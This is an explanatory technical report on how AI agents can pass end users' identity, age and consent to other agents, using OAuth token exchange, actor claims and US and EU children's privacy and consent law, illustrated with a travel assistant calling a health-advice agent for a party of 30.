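# Passing End Users' Identity and Consent from One AI Agent to Another

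## Who stands behind an agent's request

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out, usually through other services. Agents can also delegate work to each other. For example, a trip-planning agent can query another company's specialist agent about which vaccinations a traveller needs. Passing end users' identity and consent between agents means including with such a request reliable information about the person it concerns: who they are (or at least their age and where they live), what the first agent may do for them, and what they have agreed to. Without this information, the second agent may be able to identify only the company that sent the request. It could then give a child advice meant for adults, or process health details that someone never agreed to share.

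Many proposals for agents build on OAuth, a family of standards that companies have long used to let one online service act for a person at another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes identity standards, finds that OAuth works well while a single organisation controls the services and the agent works synchronously with its user. It works less well when agents cross between organisations or act for several people at once. A travel company's assistant that consults a health company's agent about a whole tour group faces both difficulties.

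### The parties

An end user is a person for whom an agent makes a request, or a user of the service whom the result affects. In the travel case, every traveller is an end user, including those who never messaged the assistant. The travel assistant is the calling agent because it sends the request. The health-advice agent is the called agent because it receives the request and does the work. Each agent has an operator, the company that deploys it and is responsible for its use. The travel company will normally have accounts and payment details for at least some of the travellers, but the health company may have no relationship with any of them.

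There is also the authorization server, a service that checks credentials and issues tokens. A token is a signed, time-limited statement of who is asking and what they may do, and it is sent with a request. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the main internet standards body, gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print pictures she keeps at a photo-sharing service, without giving the printer her password. She signs in at an authorization server that the photo service trusts, and that server issues the printer a token for the pictures. The printer corresponds to the calling agent and the photo service to the called agent. The comparison is imperfect because the woman has an account at the photo service, while a traveller may not know that the health company exists.

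### Authentication, authorization and the token

Authentication establishes who someone is, or what a piece of software is, while authorization determines what they may do. When an agent acts for a person, South counts two separate authentication tasks: confirming that the agent is the software it claims to be, and confirming who the user is and which permissions she meant to give it. The first can succeed without the second, as when a health company is certain that it is dealing with the travel assistant but doesn't know whom the assistant is working for.

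Many commercial authorization servers issue tokens as JSON Web Tokens, or JWTs, a format that Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *RFC 7519*, define. A signed JWT is a string in three parts with full stops between them. The header states how the issuer signed the token, the payload holds the claims (a claim is one named fact), and the signature protects both. After decoding, the payload of a token from the travel assistant might look like this:

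```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.health.example",
  "sub": "travel-assistant",
  "aud": "https://advice.health.example",
  "exp": 1791374400
}
```

The issuer, "iss", is the health company's authorization server. The subject, "sub", is the party that the claims are about. The audience, "aud", is the service the token is meant for, and any other service should reject it. The expiry time, "exp", is given in seconds since the start of 1970, and this token expires at noon UTC on 7 October 2026. If somebody changes the subject after the token is issued, the signature no longer matches. The signature does not hide the contents, so anyone who holds an unencrypted token can read it.

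Bertocci's *RFC 9068*, a standard for JWTs used as OAuth access tokens, lists the checks a receiver must make. The token must be of the right type, the issuer must exactly match the expected one, the audience must include the receiver, the signature must verify with the issuer's keys, and the expiry time must be in the future (give or take a few minutes for clocks that disagree). A token that passes is a recent statement by the expected issuer to this particular service, but its truth still depends on how carefully the issuer checked the facts.

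All of this depends on the receiver trusting the token's issuer. Within a trust domain, meaning the services that accept the same issuer's tokens, that trust is established in advance, but between companies it often isn't. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a service receiving a token from another organisation typically has no prior reason to trust the issuer and no shared scheme for interpreting the permissions in the token.

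### What the called agent receives by default

The subject in the example is a piece of software, which is normal. The health company's authorization server has registered the travel company as a customer, but none of the travellers. Bertocci recommends that the subject field identify the client application when a machine obtains a token with no person involved, and the person when someone has approved the access. A receiver therefore has to distinguish the two cases. Bertocci warns that a malicious client that can choose its own identifier may exploit this double use by picking one that matches a powerful user's. According to Duende Software's *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026), some identity providers leave the field out of machine-to-machine tokens.

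Many callers present less than this. An API key, for example, is a secret string that a service links to an account, and it contains no claims. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry report in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. These figures are second-hand, so they are only a rough guide. When several agents share a key, the called agent cannot tell from the key which one is asking.

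In Google's early documentation for A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, the caller obtains its credentials outside the protocol and sends them in the HTTP headers, separately from the text of the request. Each message has one of two roles, "user" or "agent". The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* describes the client as an application or agent that works for a user "or another system". The code comments in *ra2a 0.10.1*, an independent A2A software library, explain the user role as "Message from the user/client". A paragraph that the travel assistant composed can therefore reach the health agent under the role "user", so the role is not evidence that a person is present, let alone an adult.

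South observes that when someone clicks a button or submits a form, the action clearly records what they intended. An agent has to interpret loose instructions, so a request that reaches a second agent contains the first agent's reading of what somebody wanted, and perhaps no trace of the original words.

An intermediary between the two agents can remove still more information. KubeMQ's *Authentication*, the documentation for a commercial message gateway, describes how the gateway verifies the caller's token, strips it from the request and forwards only a caller identifier to the called agent. Keeping reusable credentials away from an agent is sensible, but if the token also contained a traveller's age band, the health agent would not receive the age band unless the gateway passed it on separately.

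### Four things that people run together

"Knowing the user" can mean knowing a person's identity, attributes, authority or consent. A called agent can know any one of these without knowing the others.

Identity is who the person is. If the health agent receives only a verified account identifier for a user named Anna, it could recognise her again next week, but it could not determine how old she is, whether the assistant may order anything in her name, or whether she wants anyone to know about her asthma.

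An attribute is a fact about a person that need not reveal who they are. For example, knowing that one traveller is 15 and lives in Germany is enough for the health agent to choose advice that suits a teenager there, even though thousands of people fit that description. These attributes don't permit the assistant to act for the traveller or record that he agreed to anything.

Authority is what the agent may do for the person. For example, an employer's administrator might let the assistant reserve a clinic appointment for whoever joins a company trip, using a token whose subject value is random and never reused. Bertocci describes such changing values as a way to stop a service from linking one request to the next. The health agent can make the reservation, but it does not have the traveller's name or age, and nobody has asked for the traveller's consent.

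Consent is what the person agreed to. A clinic might hold form 4471, in which the signer agreed on 2 September to share health details with the health agent for travel advice. If the list matching form numbers to names is in another system, the health agent has a record of consent but not the signer's identity or age. The assistant still has no token to fetch the health details.

Authority and consent are easy to confuse, probably because in an ordinary OAuth sign-in, a person's click on the approval screen both records her agreement and leads to the token. When an administrator approves access for everyone in a company, an application can get a token for an employee without that employee's agreement.

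Standard tokens alone do not ensure that the receiving agent learns a user's age, country or consent. Bertocci requires seven claims in every access token, and none of them covers these facts. An issuer may add others, but *RFC 7519*, by Jones and colleagues, requires software to ignore any claim it does not understand unless the application specifically requires otherwise. If the travel company invents a claim for age bands and the health company's software does not recognize it, the token can pass every check while the health agent treats a child like any other user.

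### Delegation and impersonation

A token that names a person should also name the agent acting for them. Token exchange means trading one token for another that suits the next service. Its standard, *RFC 8693* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for software to act for someone. Under impersonation, the software presents a token that names only the person, so the receiver cannot tell the software from the person within the rights the token grants. Under delegation, the software keeps its own identity, because the token names the person as subject and the software in an actor claim, "act".

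| Token that the assistant presents | Subject ("sub") | Actor ("act") | What the health agent can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | travel-assistant | none | Which software is calling, but not for whom |
| Impersonation | traveller-17 | none | Which traveller the request concerns, but not that software is acting for them |
| Delegation | traveller-17 | travel-assistant | Which traveller it concerns and which agent represents them |

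An issuer can restrict an impersonation token to a narrow task, a few minutes or a single use, but the token still doesn't show that an agent is acting for the user. South notes that services today often log an agent's call the same way as the user's own, so nobody can later work out which of them acted. A more immediate risk for the health agent is that it may mistake the assistant's summary of a symptom for the patient's own account.

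One of Bertocci's seven required claims, "client_id", identifies the software that requested the token, so a careful receiver might identify the assistant even when the actor claim is missing. But "client_id" does not show that the traveller delegated anything to the assistant. The actor claim is meant to record that delegation.

### A party of 30

A delegation token of this kind has one subject, which reflects the design of OAuth. South explains that OAuth lets software act for one human with some of that human's permissions. In South's example of how this goes wrong, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, and it may reveal salaries to colleagues who have no right to see them.

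Suppose the travel assistant sends the health-advice agent a single request for a party of 30. Of the travellers, 26 are adults, three are aged 13 to 17 and one is 12. Twenty live in California and ten in Germany. Twenty-seven have agreed to share health details and three have not. If the assistant presents its company's own token, the token identifies none of the travellers. If it presents a delegation token from the adult who organised the trip, the token identifies only that adult, and the health agent may apply that adult's permissions and choices to everyone else.

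The assistant could improve its message by including the totals. Four travellers are under 18 and three have refused, so at most seven people are in either group, and at least 23 must be adults who agreed. By the same arithmetic, at least 13 of those adults live in California and at least three in Germany. But the health agent still could not identify any of them. A person's policy profile is the set of facts that decides which rules apply to them. Three age bands, two places and two answers on consent allow twelve possible profiles, and the totals do not show which traveller has which. The 12-year-old might live in either place and might be one of the three who refused. If the message also contains health notes on all 30 travellers, the agent cannot tell which three sets of notes it should not have received.

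Which of these 30 people can the health agent protect, and how would it know?

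## Deciding which facts about each person the called agent needs

The health agent needs only the facts that decide which rules apply to each traveller. Passport scans of all 30 travellers would give it a great deal of data that it has no use for. The agent's operator can identify the necessary facts by asking what triggers each rule, which fact settles whether the rule applies, and how exact and recent that fact has to be. The operator should also check whom each rule binds, because some duties fall on the travel company alone, and in one case the law may stop the company from passing the fact on.

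### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) will give many apps a standard statement of a user's age. Nobody has to send or use this statement until the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislation-tracking website GovBuddy has the original text in *AB 1043* (2025) and the amendments the governor signed on 10 September 2026 in *AB 1856* (2026).

Under the amended act, the company that provides a device's operating system must ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account. It converts the answer into one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. An app's developer must request the band when someone downloads and launches the app, and the operating-system provider or the app store supplies it. From then on, the law treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer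 ignores the band it received. If the developer has its own clear and convincing information about the user's age, it must use that instead. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

California's act does not require anyone to verify a user's age. Mondaq's *California Takes Action On Youth Online Safety* (2025) notes that the operating-system provider passes on whatever the account holder entered, and the act protects companies acting in good faith from liability for a wrong age signal. The age band is therefore an unverified statement by the account holder, though a receiving developer must treat it as the main evidence of age.

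The act doesn't work well for a chain of agents. The signal describes the primary user of one device, so if the organiser books the whole trip on her phone, the travel company learns that she is 18 or over but nothing about the other 29. The health agent probably can't request signals itself, because the act forbids anyone from requesting one unless this or another law requires it. The act requires this of whoever has an application in an app store, and an agent that runs on a company's server and answers only other agents doesn't seem to count as one. GovBuddy's summary of the amendments says they extend "application" to online services, but the signed text contains no such change.

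The travel company might not be allowed to forward the signal either. A developer must use it to comply with applicable law but must not share it with a third party for a purpose the act does not require. The travel company could argue that the health agent needs the age band to obey some other law, but it would be safer to send age information it collected itself, such as the birth dates from the flight bookings. The restriction does not cover those dates, although ordinary privacy law still does. The amendments give a similar example, in which age details that an account holder supplies about another user on the account can count as the clear and convincing information that overrides a signal.

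The act does not require a new age signal at every login and permits periodic signals. Someone in the "at least 13 and under 16" age band will always be at least 13 but will eventually turn 16, so an outdated band can only make them look younger than they are. For most child protections, that is the safer error.

### Actual knowledge, and the company that never asks

Whether the main US federal rule on children's data applies can depend on what a company knows. The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* (eCFR, 2013, with later amendments) implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and covers children under 13. It binds commercial services directed to children and any other commercial service with actual knowledge that it is collecting or maintaining a child's personal information. These services must notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before collecting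 the information.

The rule does not define actual knowledge. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, explains in its guidance *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* that a company has actual knowledge when it asks for and receives information that reveals the user's age. A birth date or an answer to "What grade are you in?" is enough. A service for a general audience has no duty to investigate users' ages.

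So a company that never asks usually lacks actual knowledge, but it can gain that knowledge in other ways. A parent might tell one of its representatives, or a children's website might tell an advertising network that its pages are for children. Not asking doesn't help services directed to children, because the rule covers them anyway. A service can count as directed to children even if its terms ban them, according to the FTC's *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, a set of staff answers that does not bind the Commission.

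Suppose the travel assistant's request to another agent has a field that gives one traveller's age as 12. A registration form gives a company actual knowledge even if no employee reads it, so a field like this probably gives actual knowledge to the company that runs the called agent. A remark in the body of the message, such as that a traveller has just started sixth grade, is harder to judge if only a language model processes it, because the FTC's examples of companies gaining such knowledge without asking for it mostly involve a human representative who recognises something or hears it from somebody.

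The health agent also needs to know who supplied the information. According to the staff guide, COPPA covers information that a service collects online from children, but not information about children that parents or other adults provide. If the organiser typed in that the 12-year-old has asthma, COPPA does not govern the collection. If the child told the travel assistant, COPPA may apply to the travel company, and perhaps to the health company if it knows the information came from a child. A request that contains only the assistant's summary, "traveller 12 has asthma", does not show who supplied the information.

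It is becoming harder for companies to avoid legal duties to minors by not knowing users' ages. Congress passed no new law on minors online in 2026, but National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026) lists several state privacy laws that also cover companies that willfully disregard a user's age, and Maryland's covers a company that should have known. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* describes a pending Senate bill that would also count knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances. Mondaq's *New Laws Target Youth-Facing AI And Online Services* (2026) reports that California's AB 2246 will apply from 1 January 2027 to services that children are likely to use. Those services must estimate users' ages with reasonable certainty or give everyone the protections meant for children.

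If a called agent that cannot obtain ages takes the second course, the 26 adults in the party receive advice and settings designed for a child.

### Chatbot laws and model providers' rules

California also regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, such as by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law in force in late 2026 is SB 243 (full text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*, 2025). If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The relevant fact is whether the user is under 18.

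SB 243 exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations. A travel assistant that only makes bookings is probably exempt, but one that chats with lonely travellers for weeks might not be. The duty falls on the company that makes the chatbot platform available to a user in California. A health agent that answers one question from another agent has no relationship with any traveller, so the law is unlikely to bind its operator.

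SB 1119 will replace the duties that depend on knowing a user is a minor. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows that an operator will have to either determine ages through the state's age-signal system (or a fallback in another statute) or apply the child protections to all users. The office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, describes age assurance as mandatory and does not list the option of protecting all users among the bill's requirements. Most of the new protections start on 1 July 2027. If the repeal of the old duties takes effect on 1 January, as is usual in California, neither set of detailed duties toward minors will apply in the first half of 2027.

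One of the new duties requires the operator of a companion chatbot to take reasonable measures to stop it from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. This matters for a health agent that the chatbot calls, even if the law does not bind the health agent's operator. Suppose a 15-year-old in California describes a rash to a travel assistant that counts as a companion chatbot. The assistant forwards the question, the health agent returns a diagnosis, and the assistant repeats it. The travel company now has a compliance problem that it could have avoided by telling the health agent that the user was a minor.

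Language model providers also set rules, which bind whichever operator holds the account. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to be at least 18, but its guidelines for organisations that serve minors let business customers build products for younger people if they add safeguards such as age checks and content filtering. OpenAI's December 2024 consumer terms required users to be at least 13, or their country's minimum age if higher, and to have a parent's permission if under 18. Its 2023 business terms barred customers from sending it personal information about children under 13 or below "the applicable age of digital consent". Such a term would make the health company responsible for applying an age threshold that varies with the child's country. Both providers revise their terms, so an operator has to check the version in its current contract.

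### Where the person lives, where they are and where the service is offered

The label "Germany" on a request might mean that the traveller lives there, is there now, or booked through a German website, and which of these facts matters depends on the law.

Whether COPPA applies depends partly on where the service is based. According to the FTC's staff guide, a foreign service must comply if it targets children in the United States or knowingly collects their information. A service based in the United States must also comply when it collects information from foreign children. If the travel company is American, COPPA protects a 12-year-old who messages its assistant, whether the child lives in California or Germany.

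California's chatbot laws refer to "a user in the state". On a plain reading this includes a German teenager on holiday in Los Angeles.

Under Article 3, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a company's processing in the context of an establishment in the Union, wherever the people concerned live. If the health company provides its service through an office in Berlin, the regulation covers all 30 travellers, including the 20 Californians. It also covers companies outside the Union that offer goods or services to people in the Union, and in that case people's physical presence there matters more than their residence or nationality.

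However, a person's presence in the EU does not by itself make the GDPR apply to a service. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives two examples in its guidelines on territorial scope. A news app aimed only at the American market is not covered when an American tourist uses it in Europe. An American city-map app that serves tourists in Paris and Rome is covered, because it targets people while they are in those cities. A travel assistant that helps Californians during a week in Munich is more like the map app.

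A country is usually precise enough for the health agent, with the state added for people in the United States. The agent does not need an address. A traveller's residence seldom changes between booking and departure, but their location can change within a day, so the location should be current when the request is made. The countries where the two companies are established also matter, and each operator should record them once, when it sets up the connection.

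### When an age band contains the threshold

Under Article 8 of the GDPR, whether a child can consent alone to the processing of their data depends on their age and the member state. The article applies when a company relies on consent to process a child's data and offers an online service directly to the child. If the child is under 16, a holder of parental responsibility must give or authorise the consent. Member states may lower this age to as low as 13, so the age of digital consent differs across the Union.

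| Member state | Age of digital consent | What the band "13 to 15" tells the called agent |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 13 | Everyone in the band can consent alone |
| Austria | 14 | Not enough: a 13-year-old needs a parent and a 14-year-old does not |
| France | 15 | Not enough: a 14-year-old needs a parent and a 15-year-old does not |
| Germany | 16 | Everyone in the band needs a parent |

California's band of 13 to 15 therefore settles the question in Belgium and Germany but not in Austria or France. The travel assistant's message in the running example uses a wider band, 13 to 17, which does not settle it in Germany either because the threshold there is 16. The problem also arises within the United States. National Law Review reports that Arkansas defines a teen as someone aged 13 to 16, which splits California's band of 16 and 17.

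These ages can also change. In 2025 the Spanish government sent parliament a bill to raise Spain's age from 14 to 16. Software should look up the current age for each country instead of relying on a fixed list.

It isn't always clear which country's age applies. In its guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board warns that companies may have to follow the law of each member state where they offer a service, not only the one where they have their main office. If a 14-year-old from Austria uses the assistant in Germany, the cautious choice is to apply the higher of the two countries' ages.

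Instead of sending an age, the travel company could say whether the traveller can legally consent alone. This reveals less about the traveller, but the health company then has to rely on the travel company's knowledge of the law. Alternatively, the travel company could send a minor's age in whole years and the country, which would let the health company check every age threshold in this section. For an adult, "18 or over" is enough.

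Article 8 doesn't apply if the company relies on a legal ground other than consent, or if an adult uses the service and the child never does. Under a recital in the GDPR, parental consent also should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. It is debatable whether vaccination advice from a commercial agent counts as such a service, so a company should not assume that it does.

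### Three kinds of consent

"Consent" in a log or a token can mean a person's agreement to data processing, approval of an agent's access, or a parent's permission. The health agent may need all three for the same traveller.

Consent to data processing is a person's own agreement that a particular company may use their data for a particular purpose. Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed by a statement or clear action. Article 9 requires explicit consent when a company relies on consent to use health details. The organiser usually cannot consent for another adult. If she ticks a box that reads "everyone in my party agrees", the travel company has only her word that they agreed, not their consent.

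An OAuth grant, which is a user's approval of an agent's access, might let the travel assistant read Anna's vaccination record at a clinic. The grant normally leaves out which other companies may receive the record, and why. A company can ask for consent to data processing on the same screen if the request is separate and clearly worded. The consent record must then show both answers, because Anna may let the assistant read her vaccination record but not send it to others.

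Under COPPA, a parent consents on the child's behalf, and the method of obtaining consent must be reasonably calculated to ensure that the adult is the child's parent. Accepted methods include a signed form, a card payment that notifies the account holder of each transaction, and a call with trained staff. The organiser of a school trip will not be the parent of most of the children on it. Parents must also be able to agree to the collection of a child's data without agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The notice to the parent must name those third parties or describe their categories, and state the purposes of the disclosure. A parent who approved the travel assistant's collection of data may therefore not have approved its disclosure to the health company.

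### Whether consent given to the caller reaches the called agent's operator

Under the GDPR, the answer depends on the health company's role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, while a processor handles the data for a controller, under a contract and on the controller's instructions. The travel company is a controller because it decided to collect the travellers' health details for its trips.

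If the health company looks up vaccinations for the travel company, follows its instructions and deletes the data afterwards, it is a processor and needs no consent of its own. The travel company still needs explicit consent or another valid ground for the health data. If the health company keeps the notes to improve its product, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen its own purpose. It may well be a controller from the start if its clinicians decide what information they need and how long to keep it. In either case, as a controller, it must have its own legal ground.

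The health company, as a controller, can rely on the consent travellers gave the travel company if that consent covered the health company. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a request for consent should name all the other controllers that want to rely on the original consent. Agreeing to share data with "selected partners" is therefore not enough, but the health company can probably rely on a traveller's consent if they agreed that it, specifically, may receive their health details for vaccination advice.

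Article 7 also requires the health company to be able to demonstrate, when it uses the data, that the person consented. The clinic's form 4471 is not enough if the health company cannot match it to a traveller. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. If Anna signed on 2 September and withdrew on 5 October, a copy of the form still looks valid on 7 October. An outdated consent record exposes the person's data, so the called agent needs to know whether the consent still stands. How it can check this depends on how the companies sign and exchange the record.

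Under Article 7, valid consent also depends on whether the person had a real choice. If the travel company refuses to book anyone who will not share health details that the trip does not require, the consent may not be free. Consent may also not be free on a company trip, because an employee may hesitate to refuse something the employer has arranged.

The travel company asked all 30 people whether they agreed to share health details. If it ignores the three who did not agree, it risks a claim that it deceived them, whichever privacy law applies. That risk remains even though the GDPR may not protect every Californian in the party and American law often lets a company process an adult's data without prior consent. Some of the 27 agreements may also be invalid, because up to four of those travellers could be minors, and a German traveller under 16 may need a parent's authorisation.

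### The required facts for the party of 30

The table applies if the organiser booked for everyone on her own phone and the travel company has the totals given earlier. "Responsible party" means whoever must obtain the fact or act on it.

| Protection | Fact needed | Precision | Freshness | Responsible party | In the party of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California age signal, from 2027 | Age of the device's primary user | Four bands | At download and launch, with later checks optional | Operating-system provider or app store sends it; app developer requests and heeds it | Shows that the organiser is an adult and nothing about the other 29 |
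| COPPA | Whether a child under 13 supplied the data | Under 13 or not, and who supplied the data | Before collection | Any covered service that collects from the child | Applies to the 12-year-old only if the child used the assistant |
| Companion-chatbot law | Whether the user is a minor in California | Under 18 or not | During the conversation | Company that offers the chatbot to the user | Matters for up to four minors, if the assistant is a companion chatbot |
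| Choice of law | Residence, present location and the companies' locations | Country, plus state in the US | Location at the time of the request | Each operator, for its own duties | Ten live in Germany; the GDPR may also cover the 20 Californians |
| GDPR Article 8 | Age and the member state whose law applies | Whole years for minors | When the child consents | Controller that relies on the consent | "13 to 17" does not show who is under Germany's threshold of 16 |
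| Consent to data processing | Agreement to this recipient and purpose | Per person; explicit for health data | Still in force when the company uses the data | Each controller that relies on it | 27 agreed, but the totals do not identify them |
| Approval of the agent's access | Which account the agent may use, and for what | Per account and permission | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Authorization server records it; receiving service enforces it | The organiser's approval covers only her own account |
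| Parental consent | Permission from a verified parent, and which third parties it covers | Per child | Before collection, and not withdrawn since | Covered service under COPPA; controller under the GDPR | May be necessary for the 12-year-old and for Germans under 16 |

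## Issuing a token that names both the person and the agent

The health agent needs to know which traveller an age or a consent record belongs to before it can use either. A delegation token makes that link, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines the usual way to get one.

Suppose that Anna, one of the travellers, has an account at the health company and has linked it to the travel assistant. The health company's authorization server then knows both of them. (If only the travel company knew Anna, the two companies would first need a way for one to vouch for its users to the other.)

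### The exchange, step by step

When Anna linked her account, the authorization server gave the assistant a token about her. After decoding, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.health.example",
  "aud": "https://login.health.example",
  "exp": 1791374400,
  "sub": "anna-4821",
  "scope": "vaccination-advice appointments",
  "may_act": { "sub": "travel-assistant" }
}
```

The "scope" claim lists what the token permits. The token's audience is the authorization server, so the health agent should reject the token if the assistant sends it directly. The assistant has to exchange it for another token first. The assistant also has its own token, with "travel-assistant" as the subject.

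The software around the language model should exchange the tokens. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft guide to using existing standards for agents. It bars the model from any access to credentials. Otherwise, an attacker could plant text that induces the model to reveal them.

The assistant's software sends the authorization server one HTTP request with these parameters:

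| Parameter | Required? | Value in Anna's case |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | Yes | urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange |
| subject_token | Yes | Anna's token |
| subject_token_type | Yes | urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt |
| actor_token | No | The assistant's own token |
| actor_token_type | Only with an actor token | urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt |
| resource | No | https://advice.health.example, the address of the target service |
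| audience | No | Absent; it would give an agreed name for the target service instead of an address |
| scope | No | vaccination-advice |
| requested_token_type | No | Absent, so the authorization server chooses |

The actor token is optional, but in the standard's example, a request with only a subject token produces an impersonation token, which would hide the assistant from the health agent. An operator that wants agents to stay visible should set its authorization server to refuse requests without an actor token.

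A request can also name several target services. The new token grants every requested permission at each one, so two permissions at three services make six combinations. Because the standard allows this, whether a token is limited to one service depends on what the agent requests and what the server's policy permits.

The authorization server validates both tokens and applies its policy. It should also authenticate the software that sent the request. Jones and colleagues let each deployment decide whether to do this, but warn that without it, anyone who steals a token like Anna's can exchange it for other tokens.

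The "may_act" claim in Anna's token identifies a party that may act for her. The server can compare it with the subject of the actor token, and here the two match. If a hotel-booking agent had obtained Anna's token and sent it with its own actor token, the server could refuse with the error "invalid_request". The error "invalid_target" means that the server will not issue a token for the requested service. The scope, not the "may_act" claim, limits what the assistant may do for Anna. A server can also rely on other evidence of her permission, such as an earlier approval in its records.

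The server then decides how much of Anna's authority to pass on. Her token covers advice and appointments, but the assistant asked only for advice. The standard suggests limiting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but sets no limits. If the server grants a different scope from the one requested, its response must include the scope it granted.

The new token arrives in a field called "access_token". After decoding, its main claims are:

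```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.health.example",
  "aud": "https://advice.health.example",
  "exp": 1791372900,
  "sub": "anna-4821",
  "scope": "vaccination-advice",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant" }
}
```

This token works only at the health agent and only for advice, and it expires at 11:35 UTC on 7 October 2026, five minutes after the exchange. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens, so cancelling Anna's original token may leave this one valid until it expires.

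### When the called agent calls other agents

Suppose the health agent asks a clinic's agent whether Anna can get a vaccination there, and the clinic's agent asks a pharmacy's agent whether the vaccine is in stock. All three agents trust the health company's authorization server.

The health agent should not forward the token it received. The clinic's agent is not the audience and should reject it. Kasselman and colleagues call forwarding an anti-pattern because it makes tokens easier to steal and helps an intruder move from one service to the next. Instead, each agent makes its own exchange, with the token it received as the subject token. The authorization server puts the new actor on the outside and keeps the earlier ones inside it. The token that reaches the pharmacy's agent would contain:

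```json
{
  "sub": "anna-4821",
  "act": {
    "sub": "clinic-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "health-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The current actor is the clinic's agent, and the most deeply nested actor is the agent that acted first. Under Jones and colleagues' rule, the pharmacy's agent must base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The nested actors are included only for information.

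So if the health company stops trusting the travel assistant, the pharmacy's agent cannot refuse a request because the assistant is the innermost name in the token. The health company has to act earlier, while the assistant is still the current actor, by rejecting its call or refusing its token exchange. The rule is sensible because the pharmacy's agent has only the token issuer's assurance that the older entries are correct. Those entries still help anyone who later investigates how Anna's details reached a pharmacy.

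### Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow

Microsoft's identity platform has its own procedure, the on-behalf-of flow, for a service that receives a user's token and needs to call another service for that user. According to Microsoft's documentation, the service sends the user's access token to Microsoft's authorization server in a parameter called "assertion", along with its own credentials and the setting "requested_token_use=on_behalf_of". The server returns a token for the next service, limited to permissions that the user or an administrator has delegated.

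The flow has no separate actor token. The new token identifies the user and, in a claim called "azp" ("appid" in older tokens), the software that requested it. An ordinary token from this flow has no "act" claim, so it doesn't list earlier actors. If the three agents used this flow for Anna, the pharmacy's agent would receive a token naming only Anna and the clinic's agent. RFC 8693 would let it use only those two identities for an access decision anyway, but an investigator would need every company's logs to reconstruct the rest of the chain.

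Microsoft also gives a person a different "sub" value in each application. A health company that files Anna's consent record under the "sub" value from one application cannot look it up with the value from another. Microsoft provides an object identifier, "oid", that stays the same across applications in an organisation's directory.

Many companies identify an agent only through the registration of the software that requested the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) calls this implicit delegation and explains where it fails. If the travel company runs a booking agent, a visa agent and a health agent behind one registered application, the receiver cannot tell them apart.

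### Chains that start with no signed-in user

The travel company might run a nightly job that rechecks vaccination rules for all upcoming trips. Nobody is signed in, so the assistant uses OAuth's client credentials grant, in which software authenticates as itself and gets a token for its own account. The token's subject is "travel-assistant" and there is no actor. McGuinness's profile forbids an "act" claim in such a token because nobody has delegated anything.

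Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow accepts only tokens that represent users, so it cannot continue from a token whose subject is the assistant. The next service has to obtain a token as itself, and that token no longer identifies the assistant. Under RFC 8693, an authorization server could keep the assistant as the subject in later tokens, but neither approach identifies a traveller.

The assistant could write "this is for Anna" in its request, but the health agent would have to trust the assistant about that. If Anna approved the nightly check in advance, a better method is for the authorization server to issue a refresh token, which Jones and colleagues allow. Software can exchange a refresh token for new access tokens when the user is absent, and the new tokens still name Anna as their subject. The nightly job would need a separate approval from each traveller, and it could not name those who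 had never given one.

### Transaction tokens inside one company

A single question from the assistant may pass through several small services inside the health company, such as one that looks up a country's rules and another that reads Anna's vaccination record. The health agent could send each service the access token it received, but such a token often works for more than one transaction. Kasselman and colleagues describe how an attacker could find the token in a log file or crash report and use it to start a new transaction with different details.

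In their alternative, the health agent exchanges the access token for a transaction token at an issuer inside its own company. The issuer adds a unique transaction number, Anna's identity, details of this request, and facts about the caller such as its network address. Every internal service then receives the same signed context. The token is valid only for that transaction, usually for a short time. A service can't use it as an ordinary access token or change its details, for example by substituting another traveller's record for Anna's.

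The signed context is the useful part for this report. If the health company has established that a traveller is 15, the issuer could include the age band there once, and each internal service could apply the right rules without asking again or guessing. The company would have to define the age-band field itself.

A transaction token is for use within one trust domain. When the health agent has to call another company's service, it can exchange the transaction token for an access token that the service accepts.

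### Showing people which agent they are approving

RFC 8693 assumes that the assistant already has a token for Anna. It doesn't specify how the assistant gets that token or whether Anna ever sees the assistant's name. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), a draft from the software company WSO2, addresses this gap by adding the agent to the ordinary OAuth sign-in.

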